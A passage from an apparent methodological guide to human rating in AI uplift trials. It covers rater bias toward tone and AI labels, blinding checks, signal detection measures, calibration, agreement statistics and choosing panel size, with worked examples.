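|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles of writing, or about 60 per style, so their percentages are rough, and they admit that their judgements weren't strictly unbiased. The pattern in the workers' reports is still hard to explain unless tone affected what they believed. The models date from 2023, but the weakness is in the readers, and better models have not obviously fixed it.

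Length had a milder effect in the same project, raising quality scores until answers became repetitive. Raters' preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, since a longer plan may contain a necessary step that a shorter one leaves out. A regression can adjust for length, but doing so may remove real benefits of using the model along with the bias.

It is safer to reduce rater bias before scoring than to correct for it afterwards. Researchers can set the same page limit for all participants. They can also replace a general question about quality with specific ones, such as whether the instructions name a particular component or only a generic type, and can require raters to write down the evidence for each answer. Specialists with enough time to check the claims should be less swayed by tone, though they may still be influenced by it.

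### Attitudes to AI

A rater who knows that a model helped with an item may score it differently for that reason alone. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) measured this by swapping labels. They took 200 human-written texts for each of three tasks: rephrasing an encyclopedia entry, summarising a news article and arguing for an opinion. Three language models each wrote a version of every text, which made 600 pairs per task.

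Crowd workers saw a human text beside a model's text and chose the better one. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels that the researchers had secretly swapped. Three workers judged each pair in each condition, giving 16,200 judgements in all. The percentages below are the shares of judgements in favour of the text that a human had really written:

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
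|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuading | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the models' texts. Correct labels raised the human texts' share by about 15 percentage points, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22 points. The texts were identical in all three conditions, so the obvious explanation is that the workers favoured whichever texts they thought a person had written.

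In an uplift trial, the same attitude would lower the scores of participants who had used a model and so hide uplift. But these workers judged readability, clarity and persuasiveness. When the question is about harm, a rater who thinks of AI as dangerous could give higher scores instead. Since the direction of the bias is hard to predict, researchers can't simply correct for it afterwards, and blinding is the natural precaution.

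### When blinding fails

Removing labels is not enough if raters can recognise a model's writing from a phrase the model often uses, a tidy list, or a cheerful opening that the participant left in. Raters who recognise it can apply the same attitudes as those who see a label.

In the condition without labels, the workers also guessed which text a human had written. They were right 50.1% of the time for rephrasing and 49.9% for persuasion, about what chance would produce, so the blinding worked well for those two tasks. For summaries they were right 56.9% of the time, and with 1,800 guesses per task, chance alone would rarely give more than about 52%. The blinding was therefore slightly imperfect for summaries, although Zhu, Weissburg and their co-authors conclude that people could not tell the texts apart. Length may have given the summaries away, since the models' averaged 44 words and the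 human ones 36.

Those results come from members of the public reading short texts by 2024 models. A specialist who works with language models every day might recognise their style more easily, while a newer model might be harder to recognise. Each study therefore needs its own test, and asking raters to guess the source of every item takes little effort. In the petunia trial, three raters for each of 60 sets of instructions would make 180 guesses in total. Pure guessing would give about 90 correct answers on average, and usually between 77 and 103. The true range is somewhat wider, because the same clue may mislead all three raters of a set of instructions.

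Raters should guess the source of each item only after they have finished all the ratings. The workers in the label-swapping experiment guessed first and then chose the better text, which may have made them think about the source while choosing. Raters should also say how sure they are of each guess and what they based it on.

Raters' reasons for their guesses matter because raters can guess correctly without recognising a model's style. If they expect a model to help, they will attribute the best instructions to people who had one, and when the model does help, many of these guesses will be right. "It is too good for a beginner" suggests this kind of reasoning, whereas "the headings look like a chatbot's" suggests that the blinding failed. Discarding every item whose source raters guessed correctly would be a mistake, since it could remove the items on which the model helped most.

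If a pilot shows that style is the problem, researchers can put all the participants' work into one template, correct the spelling and delete conversational leftovers, while treating both groups alike and leaving the substance unchanged. They can't hide the model from the participants, because the participants have to use it. The specialists Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that people's expectations of AI can affect how they perform, and that blinding the raters only partly solves this.

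### Alarming topics

Raters may judge an incompetent plan for a frightening crime to be more dangerous than a competent plan for a less frightening one. Some evidence for this comes from PluriHarms, Li and colleagues' study of how harmful people find requests to an AI. In their regression, harm to children, self-harm and criminal activity were associated with higher harm ratings, while psychological and social harm were associated with lower ones. They conclude that people give more weight to immediate, tangible dangers than to abstract or institutional ones.

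This isn't necessarily a bias, because harm to children may be worse than most other harms. It becomes one if raters are asked to judge how well a plan would work but react to its subject instead. PluriHarms can't show how often that happens, since its raters saw only requests, not answers. A trial that gives everyone the same task largely avoids the problem, because the subject is equally alarming in both groups. A study covering several topics should compare items made with and without the model within each topic before combining the results. Researchers should also ask raters whether each item would work, and leave the seriousness of the crime to a separate question or panel.

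### Error and differences in values

The requests that most divided the PluriHarms raters lay roughly between 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is benign and 1 is unambiguously harmful. A language model had written the requests to match points on that scale, and the team deliberately chose many from the middle. The raters' 0-to-100 scale may explain part of the pattern, because ratings can spread in only one direction when nearly everyone thinks an item belongs at 0 or 100, but in both directions when it belongs in the middle. Even so, a small panel is least reliable on middling items, and a study with a limited budget might collect its extra ratings there.

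Whether researchers should try to remove such disagreement depends on its source. Kraus and Kroll distinguish three kinds of task, which the student card illustrates. Raters can see whether the card has an expiry date, so one who gets it wrong has made a mistake. They have to judge whether the card looks genuine, and careful people will sometimes differ. If they are asked whether it is wrong for an AI to help a poor student cheat a rich museum, their answers depend on personal values, and training will not produce a correct one.

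Most questions about uplift are factual. If two specialists disagree about whether a set of instructions would produce a resistant petunia, one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Researchers can therefore reasonably clarify the rubric, let raters discuss practice items and average the ratings that still differ. Decisions about which harms to study or how much risk is acceptable also depend on values. Averaging people's answers to those questions hides a real division of opinion, so researchers should report the range of views and say whom they asked.

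Repeating items helps to separate careless mistakes from stable differences between raters. A rater who gives an item 30 today and 80 next week is inconsistent, while one who gives it 80 both times may hold a different view from the rest of the panel. PluriHarms contains evidence of stable differences. GPT-4.1's predictions of a person's ratings were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average when it was given examples of that person's other ratings, compared with about 25 when it was given only group averages. But stable differences don't have to reflect different values. Some people may rate every item more harshly, and the predictions could have improved partly because the model learned this.

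Researchers can also pursue agreement too far. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study of television violence with very strict definitions. These led raters to agree closely, but also to put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A misuse rubric that counted every mention of a forged document as equally dangerous would have the same fault.

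### An assignment plan

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend about three to five raters per item, with enough overlap in the items they rate to link the whole panel. If two halves of a panel share no items, nobody can tell whether one half was harsher or had worse items.

Suppose the researchers in the petunia trial have six specialists, A to F, and want three ratings for each of the 60 sets of instructions. They can form ten trios:

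ABC, ABD, ACE, ADF, AEF, BCF, BDE, BEF, CDE, CDF

The researchers then choose three sets at random from the model group and three from the comparison group for each trio of specialists. Each specialist belongs to five trios and so rates 30 sets, 15 from each group. Every pair of specialists shares 12 sets, which lets the researchers compare their standards.

Suppose specialist A rates two points harsher than everyone else. A supplies 15 of the 90 ratings in each group, so both groups' averages fall by a third of a point and the difference between them stays the same. If A had instead rated all 30 sets from the model group and none from the other, the model group's average would have fallen by two-thirds of a point, which would hide more than half of a real gap of 1.2 points.

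The rest of the plan deals with order, time and recognition:

1. All six specialists practise on the same few sets, including a very poor one and an excellent one, and discuss their scores. These sets don't count towards the results.
2. A computer puts each specialist's 30 sets into a separate random order, with both groups in every session, and removes names and other signs of the source.
3. Each specialist rates four sets a second time without warning, two from each group, with some of the repeats falling near the end.
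4. Specialists work alone, in short sessions, and get no running totals or news of the results.
5. After submitting the last rating, each specialist guesses which sets came from people with a model, and gives a reason.

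## Collecting and reading confidence ratings

A specialist who writes "80%" beside a set of petunia instructions may mean one of three things. They may be fairly convinced that the instructions meet the criterion, for example that no step is missing. They may think that 80 out of 100 amateurs who followed the instructions would succeed. Or they may have answered yes or no and be 80% sure of that answer. These quantities can differ widely, since someone who knows the technique well may be almost certain that a plan has only a one-in-ten chance of working.

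| Quantity | Question | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the item meets the criterion | How sure are you that no step is missing, from 1 (definitely missing) to 6 (definitely complete)? | Ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the points, or an ROC curve if the right answers are known |
| Probability of success | Out of 100 amateurs who follow these instructions, how many would succeed? | Differences in percentage points, or a Brier score if the outcomes are known |
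| Confidence in the judgement | How sure are you that your last answer was right? | Comparison of confidence on right and wrong answers |

The specialists in Amazon's trial, who scored plans for likelihood of success, were estimating something close to the probability in the middle row.

A study that needs more than one of these quantities should measure them with separate questions. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (2025) did this with Japanese texts. People rated each text on a seven-point scale from "extremely AI-like" to "extremely human-like", then rated their confidence in that judgement on a six-point scale. Someone who was sure the text contained no clue either way could choose the middle of the first scale and the top of the second.

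Participants' confidence in their own work is a poor substitute for raters' judgements. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a dinner party. In one experiment with 300 people, those randomly given AI advice became more confident in themselves. In another with 200 people, the researchers removed a key step from the advice, and those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but missed key information. Researchers who relied on participants' own estimates in an uplift trial could therefore mistake false confidence for uplift.

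### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Raters who say "yes" more often than others may be better at recognising items that meet the criterion, or just more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, distinguishes between these explanations.

Suppose museum attendants have seen 200 student cards and accepted 100 of them. A rater who doesn't know the outcomes says whether an attendant would accept each card. The accepted cards look more genuine to the rater on average, but some refused cards look more genuine than some accepted ones. Signal detection theory represents the two sets of cards as overlapping bell curves on a scale of how genuine the cards look. The rater has a threshold on this scale, called the decision criterion, and says yes to every card above it.

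Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the rater can't tell the sets apart. The position of the decision criterion, c, is measured from the point midway between the curves. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to say yes, and a negative c means the rater says yes readily.

Researchers calculate both from two percentages. The hit rate, H, is the share of accepted cards to which the rater says yes, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of refused cards to which the rater says yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

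d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5, z(0.31) is about −0.5 and z(0.16) is about −1. Here are two raters who judge the same 200 cards:

| | Even-handed rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to accepted cards (H) | 69% | 50% |
| Yes to refused cards (F) | 31% | 16% |
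| d′ | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yes to all cards | 50% | 33% |
| Correct answers | 69% | 67% |

Two raters discriminate equally well, but one says yes to half the cards and the other to a third. The stricter rater has a higher criterion, c, but the same sensitivity, d′.

The share of correct answers also depends on the criterion. The effect is small here, but Wixted's encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) gives an example in which two people with the same d′ of 2 score 84% and 74%, because the lower scorer says yes far too readily.

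*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in an AI model. The study asked 19 models whether portraits were photographs or AI-generated, a task that 1,667 adults had already done. Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.41, compared with an average of 2.33 for people in their twenties. It recognised all 132 generated portraits but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as generated, so its average accuracy on the two types was 88.6%, almost the same as the young adults' 88.5%. If the two bell curves describe its judgements well, the same sensitivity with a neutral criterion would have given about 96%.

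The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves are equally wide. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (2026) warns that impressions often vary more when the thing people are looking for is present. In that case d′ changes with the criterion, although it is meant to be independent of it. In a small study, a rater may also say yes to all 25 accepted cards, which makes H equal to 1 and z(H) infinite. A common remedy is to count half a miss, which makes H 24.5/25, or 0.98.

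### From a graded scale to an ROC curve

A graded confidence scale shows a rater's performance at several thresholds instead of the single one that yes/no answers give. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (2010) uses the example of tasters who check food for rancidity. Each taster says whether the food is rancid, then whether they are sure, fairly sure or guessing. Counting only the "sure" detections is like using a strict criterion, and counting all detections, even guesses, is like using a very loose one.

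Suppose that a rater with a d′ of 1 scores the 200 student cards from 1 (certain to fail) to 4 (certain to pass):

| Rating | Accepted cards | Refused cards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 16 |
| 3 | 19 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 |
| 1 | 16 | 50 |

If only a 4 counts as yes, the hit rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 16%, the same as the strict rater's. If 3 and 4 both count, the rates are 69% and 31%, the same as the even-handed rater's. If 2, 3 and 4 all count, they are 84% and 50%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A scale with four ratings gives three points on the curve, and in general a scale gives one fewer point than it has ratings.

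The area under the curve summarises how well the rater separates the two sets, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. Joining the three points and the corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of 0.73. Stanislaw and Todorov note that straight lines usually underestimate the area, because the true curve bulges above them. For two equally wide bell curves, the exact area is the proportion of a standard bell curve below d′/√2. When d′ is 1, this area is 0.76.

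The area is also how often the rater would pick the accepted card if shown one accepted and one refused card side by side, here 76% of the time. Researchers can therefore compare a panel that gives ratings with one that makes side-by-side choices. Wixted adds that the area depends less than d′ on assumptions about the shape of the curves, which makes it the safer measure for most applied work.

### When nobody knows the right answer

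All these measures need items of both types, and the true status of each item must be known. Wixted calls testing only one type a surprisingly common mistake. In his example, someone studies 25 faces and later says "yes, I saw that one" to all 25. This could reflect an excellent memory or a habit of saying yes, and telling these apart requires also testing faces the person hasn't studied.

Researchers who test whether people can recognise generated portraits know which portraits are generated. In studies of dangerous capabilities, researchers usually don't know which plans would work, because nobody carries them out. If specialists say that 40% of the plans would work, researchers can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, so they can't calculate d′. The 40% figure doesn't show whether the specialists are strict or lenient, or whether they can tell good plans from bad.

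Researchers can still compare the groups fairly if the same blinded raters score both, since each rater then applies one criterion to every plan. They can also draw an ROC curve using group membership in place of the right answer. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen plan made with the model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen plan made without it, with ties counted as half. This area measures how far the ratings separate the groups, but it could be just as large if the raters were all impressed by the same irrelevant feature.

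Raters can also take a test on harmless items with known outcomes. Specialists in the petunia trial, for example, could rate some instructions that a laboratory has already tried. A specialist who can't tell which ones worked should probably not be on the panel. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a specialist is a suitable rater, because skill with petunias may not carry over to a different technical task.

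### Calibration and the Brier score

Unlike ratings from 1 to 6, probabilities can be checked for calibration. A rater is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But if half of all cards get past the attendant, a rater who always says "50%" is perfectly calibrated while providing no information about any particular card.

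The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average across items of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A lower score is better.

Suppose an attendant accepts five of ten cards. Two raters sort the cards into the same two piles of five, and the attendant accepts four from the better pile and one from the worse. A third rater doesn't distinguish between the cards.

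| Rater's probabilities | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every card | 10 × 0.5² / 10 | 0.25 |
| 80% for the better pile, 20% for the worse | (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 | 0.16 |
| 100% for the better pile, 0% for the worse | (8 × 0² + 2 × 1²) / 10 | 0.20 |

The last two raters separate the cards equally well, but the one who claims certainty scores worse because of two badly wrong answers.

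Kim and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the models' stated confidence in their own answers. Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 0.070, and Llama 4 Maverick had the worst, 0.437. Maverick's confidence averaged 87.5%, but its accuracy was 58.3%. It would have scored 0.25 by stating 50% confidence every time. A study that uses a language model as an automated rater should check the model's confidence as carefully as it would check a human rater's.

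### Do people know when they are right?

If raters tend to be more confident when they are right, researchers can use their confidence ratings to find doubtful items and collect more ratings on them. Otherwise, a confident panel is no more trustworthy than a hesitant one. Most of the recent evidence on this comes from people trying to recognise AI-generated images, voices or text, where the right answers are known.

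Accuracy varies widely in these studies. Kim and colleagues' 1,667 self-selected adult volunteers classified 85% of portraits correctly. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) classified 54% of images correctly. Ordinary participants in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) identified about 30% of generated faces and had an average d′ of about −0.5. A negative d′ means that they were more likely to call a face generated when it was real. The studies used different images and participants, so none of these figures is a general measure of human ability.

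People's confidence often fails to fall when a task gets harder. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, gave 172 people 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them generated:

| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| d′ | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.79 |

The generated voices were clones of particular speakers. Listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) did much better with generic AI voices (d′ = 1.30). *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports an even wider gap between confidence and performance. Its participants classified only 37.5% of voice clips correctly but often expressed moderate or high confidence.

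Ivory and colleagues measured whether each person was surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, which average confidence doesn't show. They calculated another area under a curve, which is the chance that a person's right answer carries more confidence than one of their wrong answers. It averaged 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices, where 0.5 means no insight. The voice result is slightly below 0.5, yet average confidence in the voice task was slightly higher for right answers (3.83) than for wrong ones (3.74). Both differences are tiny, so confidence about voices was probably close to uninformative.

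Confidence can also be misleading. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a person had written. Participants who were told after each answer whether it was correct were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the others, although the two groups were about equally confident on average. When participants without feedback gave the highest confidence rating, they were right less than half the time, which was their worst result at any rating. They seem to have held firm but mistaken ideas about AI writing, such as that it is stiff and formal. Specialists who rate plans seldom get feedback either, so they too could hold a mistaken idea for years.

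Other results are more encouraging. *Is this real?* (2026) found that people's confidence about deepfake videos was in line with their accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' data, people who rated their own ability higher tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.38. That correlation is across people, so it doesn't show that any one person was more confident when they were right. *Human vs. AI* (Moeßner and Adel, 2024) compared images rather than people. Its 200 participants were more accurate and more certain about images generated from longer prompts, perhaps because those images had more visible flaws. Confidence ratings thus seem most useful when items contain flaws that people can see and interpret correctly.

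### Better discrimination or more suspicion

Training can make people better at recognising generated images, or just more likely to label any image as generated. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested a 30-minute lesson on 32 US government analysts. Half judged image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse.

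Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, mainly because accuracy on real images rose by 14 points. But these figures come from a regression coefficient that, in this design, reflects how much easier one set was than the other. Comparing each set with itself before and after the lesson, using the same published estimates, gives a gain of only about 5 or 6 points overall, with about 8 for generated images and 3 for real ones.

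Their signal detection analysis avoids this problem by averaging over both orders. In this analysis, d′ rose by 0.36, and the criterion moved slightly, but not statistically significantly, towards answering "AI". The analysts therefore seem to have become better at telling the images apart, and possibly a little more suspicious. Since every analyst took the lesson, some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first 40 images.

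### Averaging the points

Researchers usually analyse a graded scale by averaging the ratings, which treats each step as equally large. Suppose that the five points on a scale for student cards correspond to a 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90% chance of getting past the attendant. Five cards made with ordinary software all score 3, and five generated cards score 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5. The software cards have the higher average, 3.0 against 2.6, but the attendant would accept about 20% of them and 39% of the generated ones. Comparing the averages would therefore suggest that the generator makes the cards less convincing, even though it nearly doubles the success rate.

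This reversal can't happen if, at every point on the scale, one group has at least as large a share of its items rated at or above that point. That group's average will then be at least as high however the points are spaced. Researchers can check this quickly, and if it holds, the spacing affects only the size of the difference, not its direction. Otherwise, they should report the full distribution of ratings instead of relying on the average.

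Average ratings can also miss real differences. When Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had people rate stories by GPT-3 models of different sizes, average ratings recovered fewer than half of the preferences the researchers expected. Their alternative, system-level probabilistic assessment, recovered the full order of the models by size. The test assumes that larger models write better stories, which is plausible for GPT-3 models but not certain.

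### Cutting the scale into yes and no

Researchers often turn a scale into a percentage by counting every rating above some cut-off as a success. The result can depend heavily on the cut-off. Suppose that raters score 100 cards made with a generator and 100 made without one, from 1 to 5:

| Ratings counted as success | With the generator | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 90% | 80% | +10 points |
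| 3 or more | 80% | 50% | +30 points |
| 4 or more | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 5 only | 10% | 15% | −5 points |

Every row describes the same ratings. The generator turned many poor cards into middling ones, but it did not increase the number of good cards and slightly reduced the number of excellent ones. A researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing the data could report large uplift, none, or a small loss.

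The cut-off matters even if a model improves every item by the same amount. Suppose it raises the quality of cards by one standard deviation, or a d′ of 1 between the groups. With a loose cut-off, 84% of the cards made with the model count as successes, compared with 50% of the others. With a very strict one, about 2.3% and 0.1% do. The difference shrinks from 34 points to about 2, while the ratio, which Vaccaro and colleagues prefer as a measure of uplift, grows from 1.7 to about 17.

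Middle categories cause the same problem. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (2025), raters judged 30 texts written entirely by people. They called 13 AI-written and 12 a mixture of human and AI writing. The false-positive rate is 43% if the "mixture" ratings count as human, 83% if they count as AI, and 72% if they are left out.

A cut-off makes sense if it matches a real decision, such as an attendant accepting or refusing a card. Researchers should choose it before they see the ratings, explain their choice, and publish the results for the other cut-offs too.

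### Weighting raters by their confidence

Giving more weight to raters who are surer of their answers seems natural, and it can change a panel's answer. Suppose two specialists say a plan would fail, each with a confidence of 3 out of 7, and a third says it would work, with a confidence of 7. The panel would conclude by simple majority that the plan would fail. Weighting the votes by confidence gives 7 for success and 6 for failure, so the panel would conclude that the plan would work.

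Weighting answers by confidence has some theoretical support. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an analysis of AI advisers, shows that a less accurate adviser can be more useful than a more accurate one if its confidence is a better guide to when it is right. But the evidence on whether human raters' confidence is a good guide is mixed. In Milička and colleagues' group without feedback, weighting would have given the most influence to the least accurate answers.

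Confidence may also reflect temperament more than skill. In Ivory and colleagues' experiment, people's average confidence about faces explained 66% of the variation in their average confidence about voices, while their d′ for faces explained only 2% of the variation in their d′ for voices. Weighting a panel of people like these by raw confidence would mostly give more weight to those who are generally confident.

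Researchers should give raters equal weight unless a test on similar items with known answers shows that weighting makes the panel more accurate. They can still ask raters how confident they are in each judgement and use low confidence to decide which items need another rater. This does little harm if confidence is uninformative, as long as they apply the same rule to both groups.

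## Checking agreement and deciding how many raters are needed

If two specialists score the same petunia instructions 3 and 8 out of 10, at least one of them is badly wrong about whether the instructions would work. Researchers should measure such disagreement before they compare the groups, because it adds noise that can hide real uplift. They rarely know which instructions would work, so agreement is often their only check on the ratings.

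### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two raters who tossed a coin for each student card would agree on about half the cards.

Cohen's kappa allows for luck when two raters sort the same items into categories:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

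A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha similarly corrects for chance, but it equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works for any number of raters, for categories or scales, and when each rater judges only some of the items.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It estimates reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or chance. Researchers have to choose between a consistency version and an absolute-agreement version. If one specialist scores three sets of instructions 3, 5 and 7, and a harsher one scores them 1, 3 and 5, their percent agreement is zero. The consistency ICC is 1, because the gap between the raters is the same two points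 on every set, while the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67, because it counts that gap as error. Consistency is enough if every rater scores every item, or if the analysis adjusts for raters' severity. Researchers need absolute agreement if they count every score of 5 or more as a success.

| Measure | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A first look at any categories | Ignores chance |
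| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories | Can be low when one category is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, incomplete ratings | Mixes steady severity with random error |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Depends on how varied the items are |

The weakness listed for alpha matters because steady severity is much easier to deal with than random error. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the AI Security Institute, gives an example with simulated scores from people and automated graders. The people gave higher scores throughout, which pushed alpha below zero, a level that suggests hopeless disagreement. Alpha rose substantially once the team subtracted each grader's usual tendency. Researchers who find a low alpha should therefore compare the raters' averages before they rewrite the rubric or replace anyone.

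The ICC can also be misleadingly high when a study pools very different items. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks. The reliability of the models' average score was 0.94 over all the items, but only 0.57 for the summaries. In a misuse study, many blank or refused answers would have the same effect, because raters would all give them a zero. Researchers should calculate reliability for the items that require judgment.

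### Low kappa when harmful items are rare

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, use an example from veterinary medicine. Two specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each eye was sound enough for the dog to breed. Nearly all were. Kowalska and colleagues then made up a second set of results with the same number of disagreements but a more even mix of answers:

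| | Real results | Rebalanced results |
|---|---|---|
| Both said yes | 52 | 27 |
| Both said no | 1 | 26 |
| Disagreed | 7 | 7 |
| Percent agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 86% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.18 | 0.77 |

In the real results, one specialist said yes to 58 eyes and the other to 53. Two people who said yes that often would agree on about 86% of eyes by chance. The specialists agreed on 88.3%, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or 0.18. A misuse study in which the model usually refuses will look like the middle column, with "harmful" in place of "no".

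Some statisticians regard this as a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that two experts may say yes to most cases because most cases really are positive, and kappa does not account for their being right. The objection is fair, but the low kappa in this example reflects a real problem, because the specialists agreed on only one of the eight eyes that received at least one "no".

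Kowalska and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement separately for each category. Agreement for a category is twice the number of items to which both raters gave that answer, divided by the total number of times the two raters gave it. It is 2/9, or 22%, for "no" and 94% for "yes". They also describe an adjusted kappa that removes the effect of rarity, which is 0.77 for the real results. With two categories, this equals twice the percent agreement minus 1, so it hides low agreement on the rare category as percent agreement does. Using more raters doesn't remove the problem, since *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* finds it in all kappa-like measures. A misuse study should publish the full table of answers, along with the agreement on harmful items.

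### How reliability grows with the panel

Suppose that a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, so that half of their variation reflects real differences between items and half is error. Averaging several raters' scores leaves the real differences alone but makes the errors partly cancel. With k raters whose errors are independent, the error variance falls to 1/k of its former size. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the resulting reliability, where ρ is the reliability of one rater:

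ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With two raters this is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and with four it is 2/2.5, or 0.80. Doubling the panel again to eight raises it only to 0.89.

Real panels show similar gains. *Better Together*, a study of people scoring intelligence reports against a rubric, found an average reliability of 0.50 for two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for fifteen. Starting from the figure for two, the formula predicts 0.60 for three and 0.88 for fifteen. However, the 95% interval for two raters ran from about 0.20 to 0.80, so a two-rater pilot is a poor basis for choosing the panel size.

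### How unreliable ratings hide uplift

Researchers often report uplift as a standardised difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Random rating errors don't change the gap on average, but they spread the scores out, so the standardised difference shrinks:

observed difference = true difference × √reliability

Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, derive this result for treatment and comparison groups. They wrote the paper partly to correct other researchers, whom they quote as saying that poor reliability matters only for comparing individuals, not groups.

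The table shows how many participants a trial needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming a true standardised difference of 0.50 and a single-rater reliability of 0.5. This number is inversely proportional to the reliability.

| Raters per item | Reliability | Observed difference | Participants per group | Ratings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 128 | 256 |
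| 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 96 | 384 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 80 | 640 |
| Perfect scores | 1.00 | 0.50 | 64 | – |

A trial with 64 participants per group, a sample size chosen by assuming perfect scores, would have about a 50% chance of detecting the uplift if only one rater scored each item.

Researchers can make up for unreliable scores with either more raters or more participants, and the better choice depends on what each costs. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, works out the cheapest combination. If one rater's reliability is ρ, each participant costs b before rating and each rating costs c, the best number of raters per item is

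k = √[(1 − ρ)/ρ × b/c]

Suppose a participant costs £400 to recruit, pay and supervise, and a specialist charges £25 to rate one set of instructions. With a reliability of 0.5, the best number of raters per item is √16, or four. The trial in the table would then cost £80,000, compared with £108,800 for one rater per item and £86,400 for either two or eight. If a rating cost as much as a participant, one rater would be best. This assumes the only aim is to detect a difference. A study that also checks for rater severity or drift needs several ratings for at least some items, regardless of cost.

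Ellis also describes correcting the observed difference by dividing it by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, an observed 0.35 becomes 0.50 again. The correction requires an accurate estimate of reliability, and it can't recover lost precision, because the confidence interval has to be widened by the same factor. Researchers can avoid the correction by reporting the difference in points on the original scale. Random error makes that difference less certain but doesn't shrink it.

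### Agreement is not accuracy

These formulas treat everything that raters agree on as real, so a mistake that all the raters make raises their agreement while lowering their accuracy.

Suppose that the variance of one rater's scores has three parts: 1 unit from the real quality of the instructions, 0.5 from a shared liking for fluent prose, and 1.5 from the rater's individual errors. A reliability analysis can't separate the first two, so the estimated reliability is (1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.5. Averaging four raters' scores raises the apparent reliability to 0.80, but only 53% of the variance in that average reflects quality. With an unlimited panel, the share would be 67%. If a model makes its users' prose more fluent, this shared preference will inflate the measured uplift, and a larger panel will make the inflated part look more certain without removing it.

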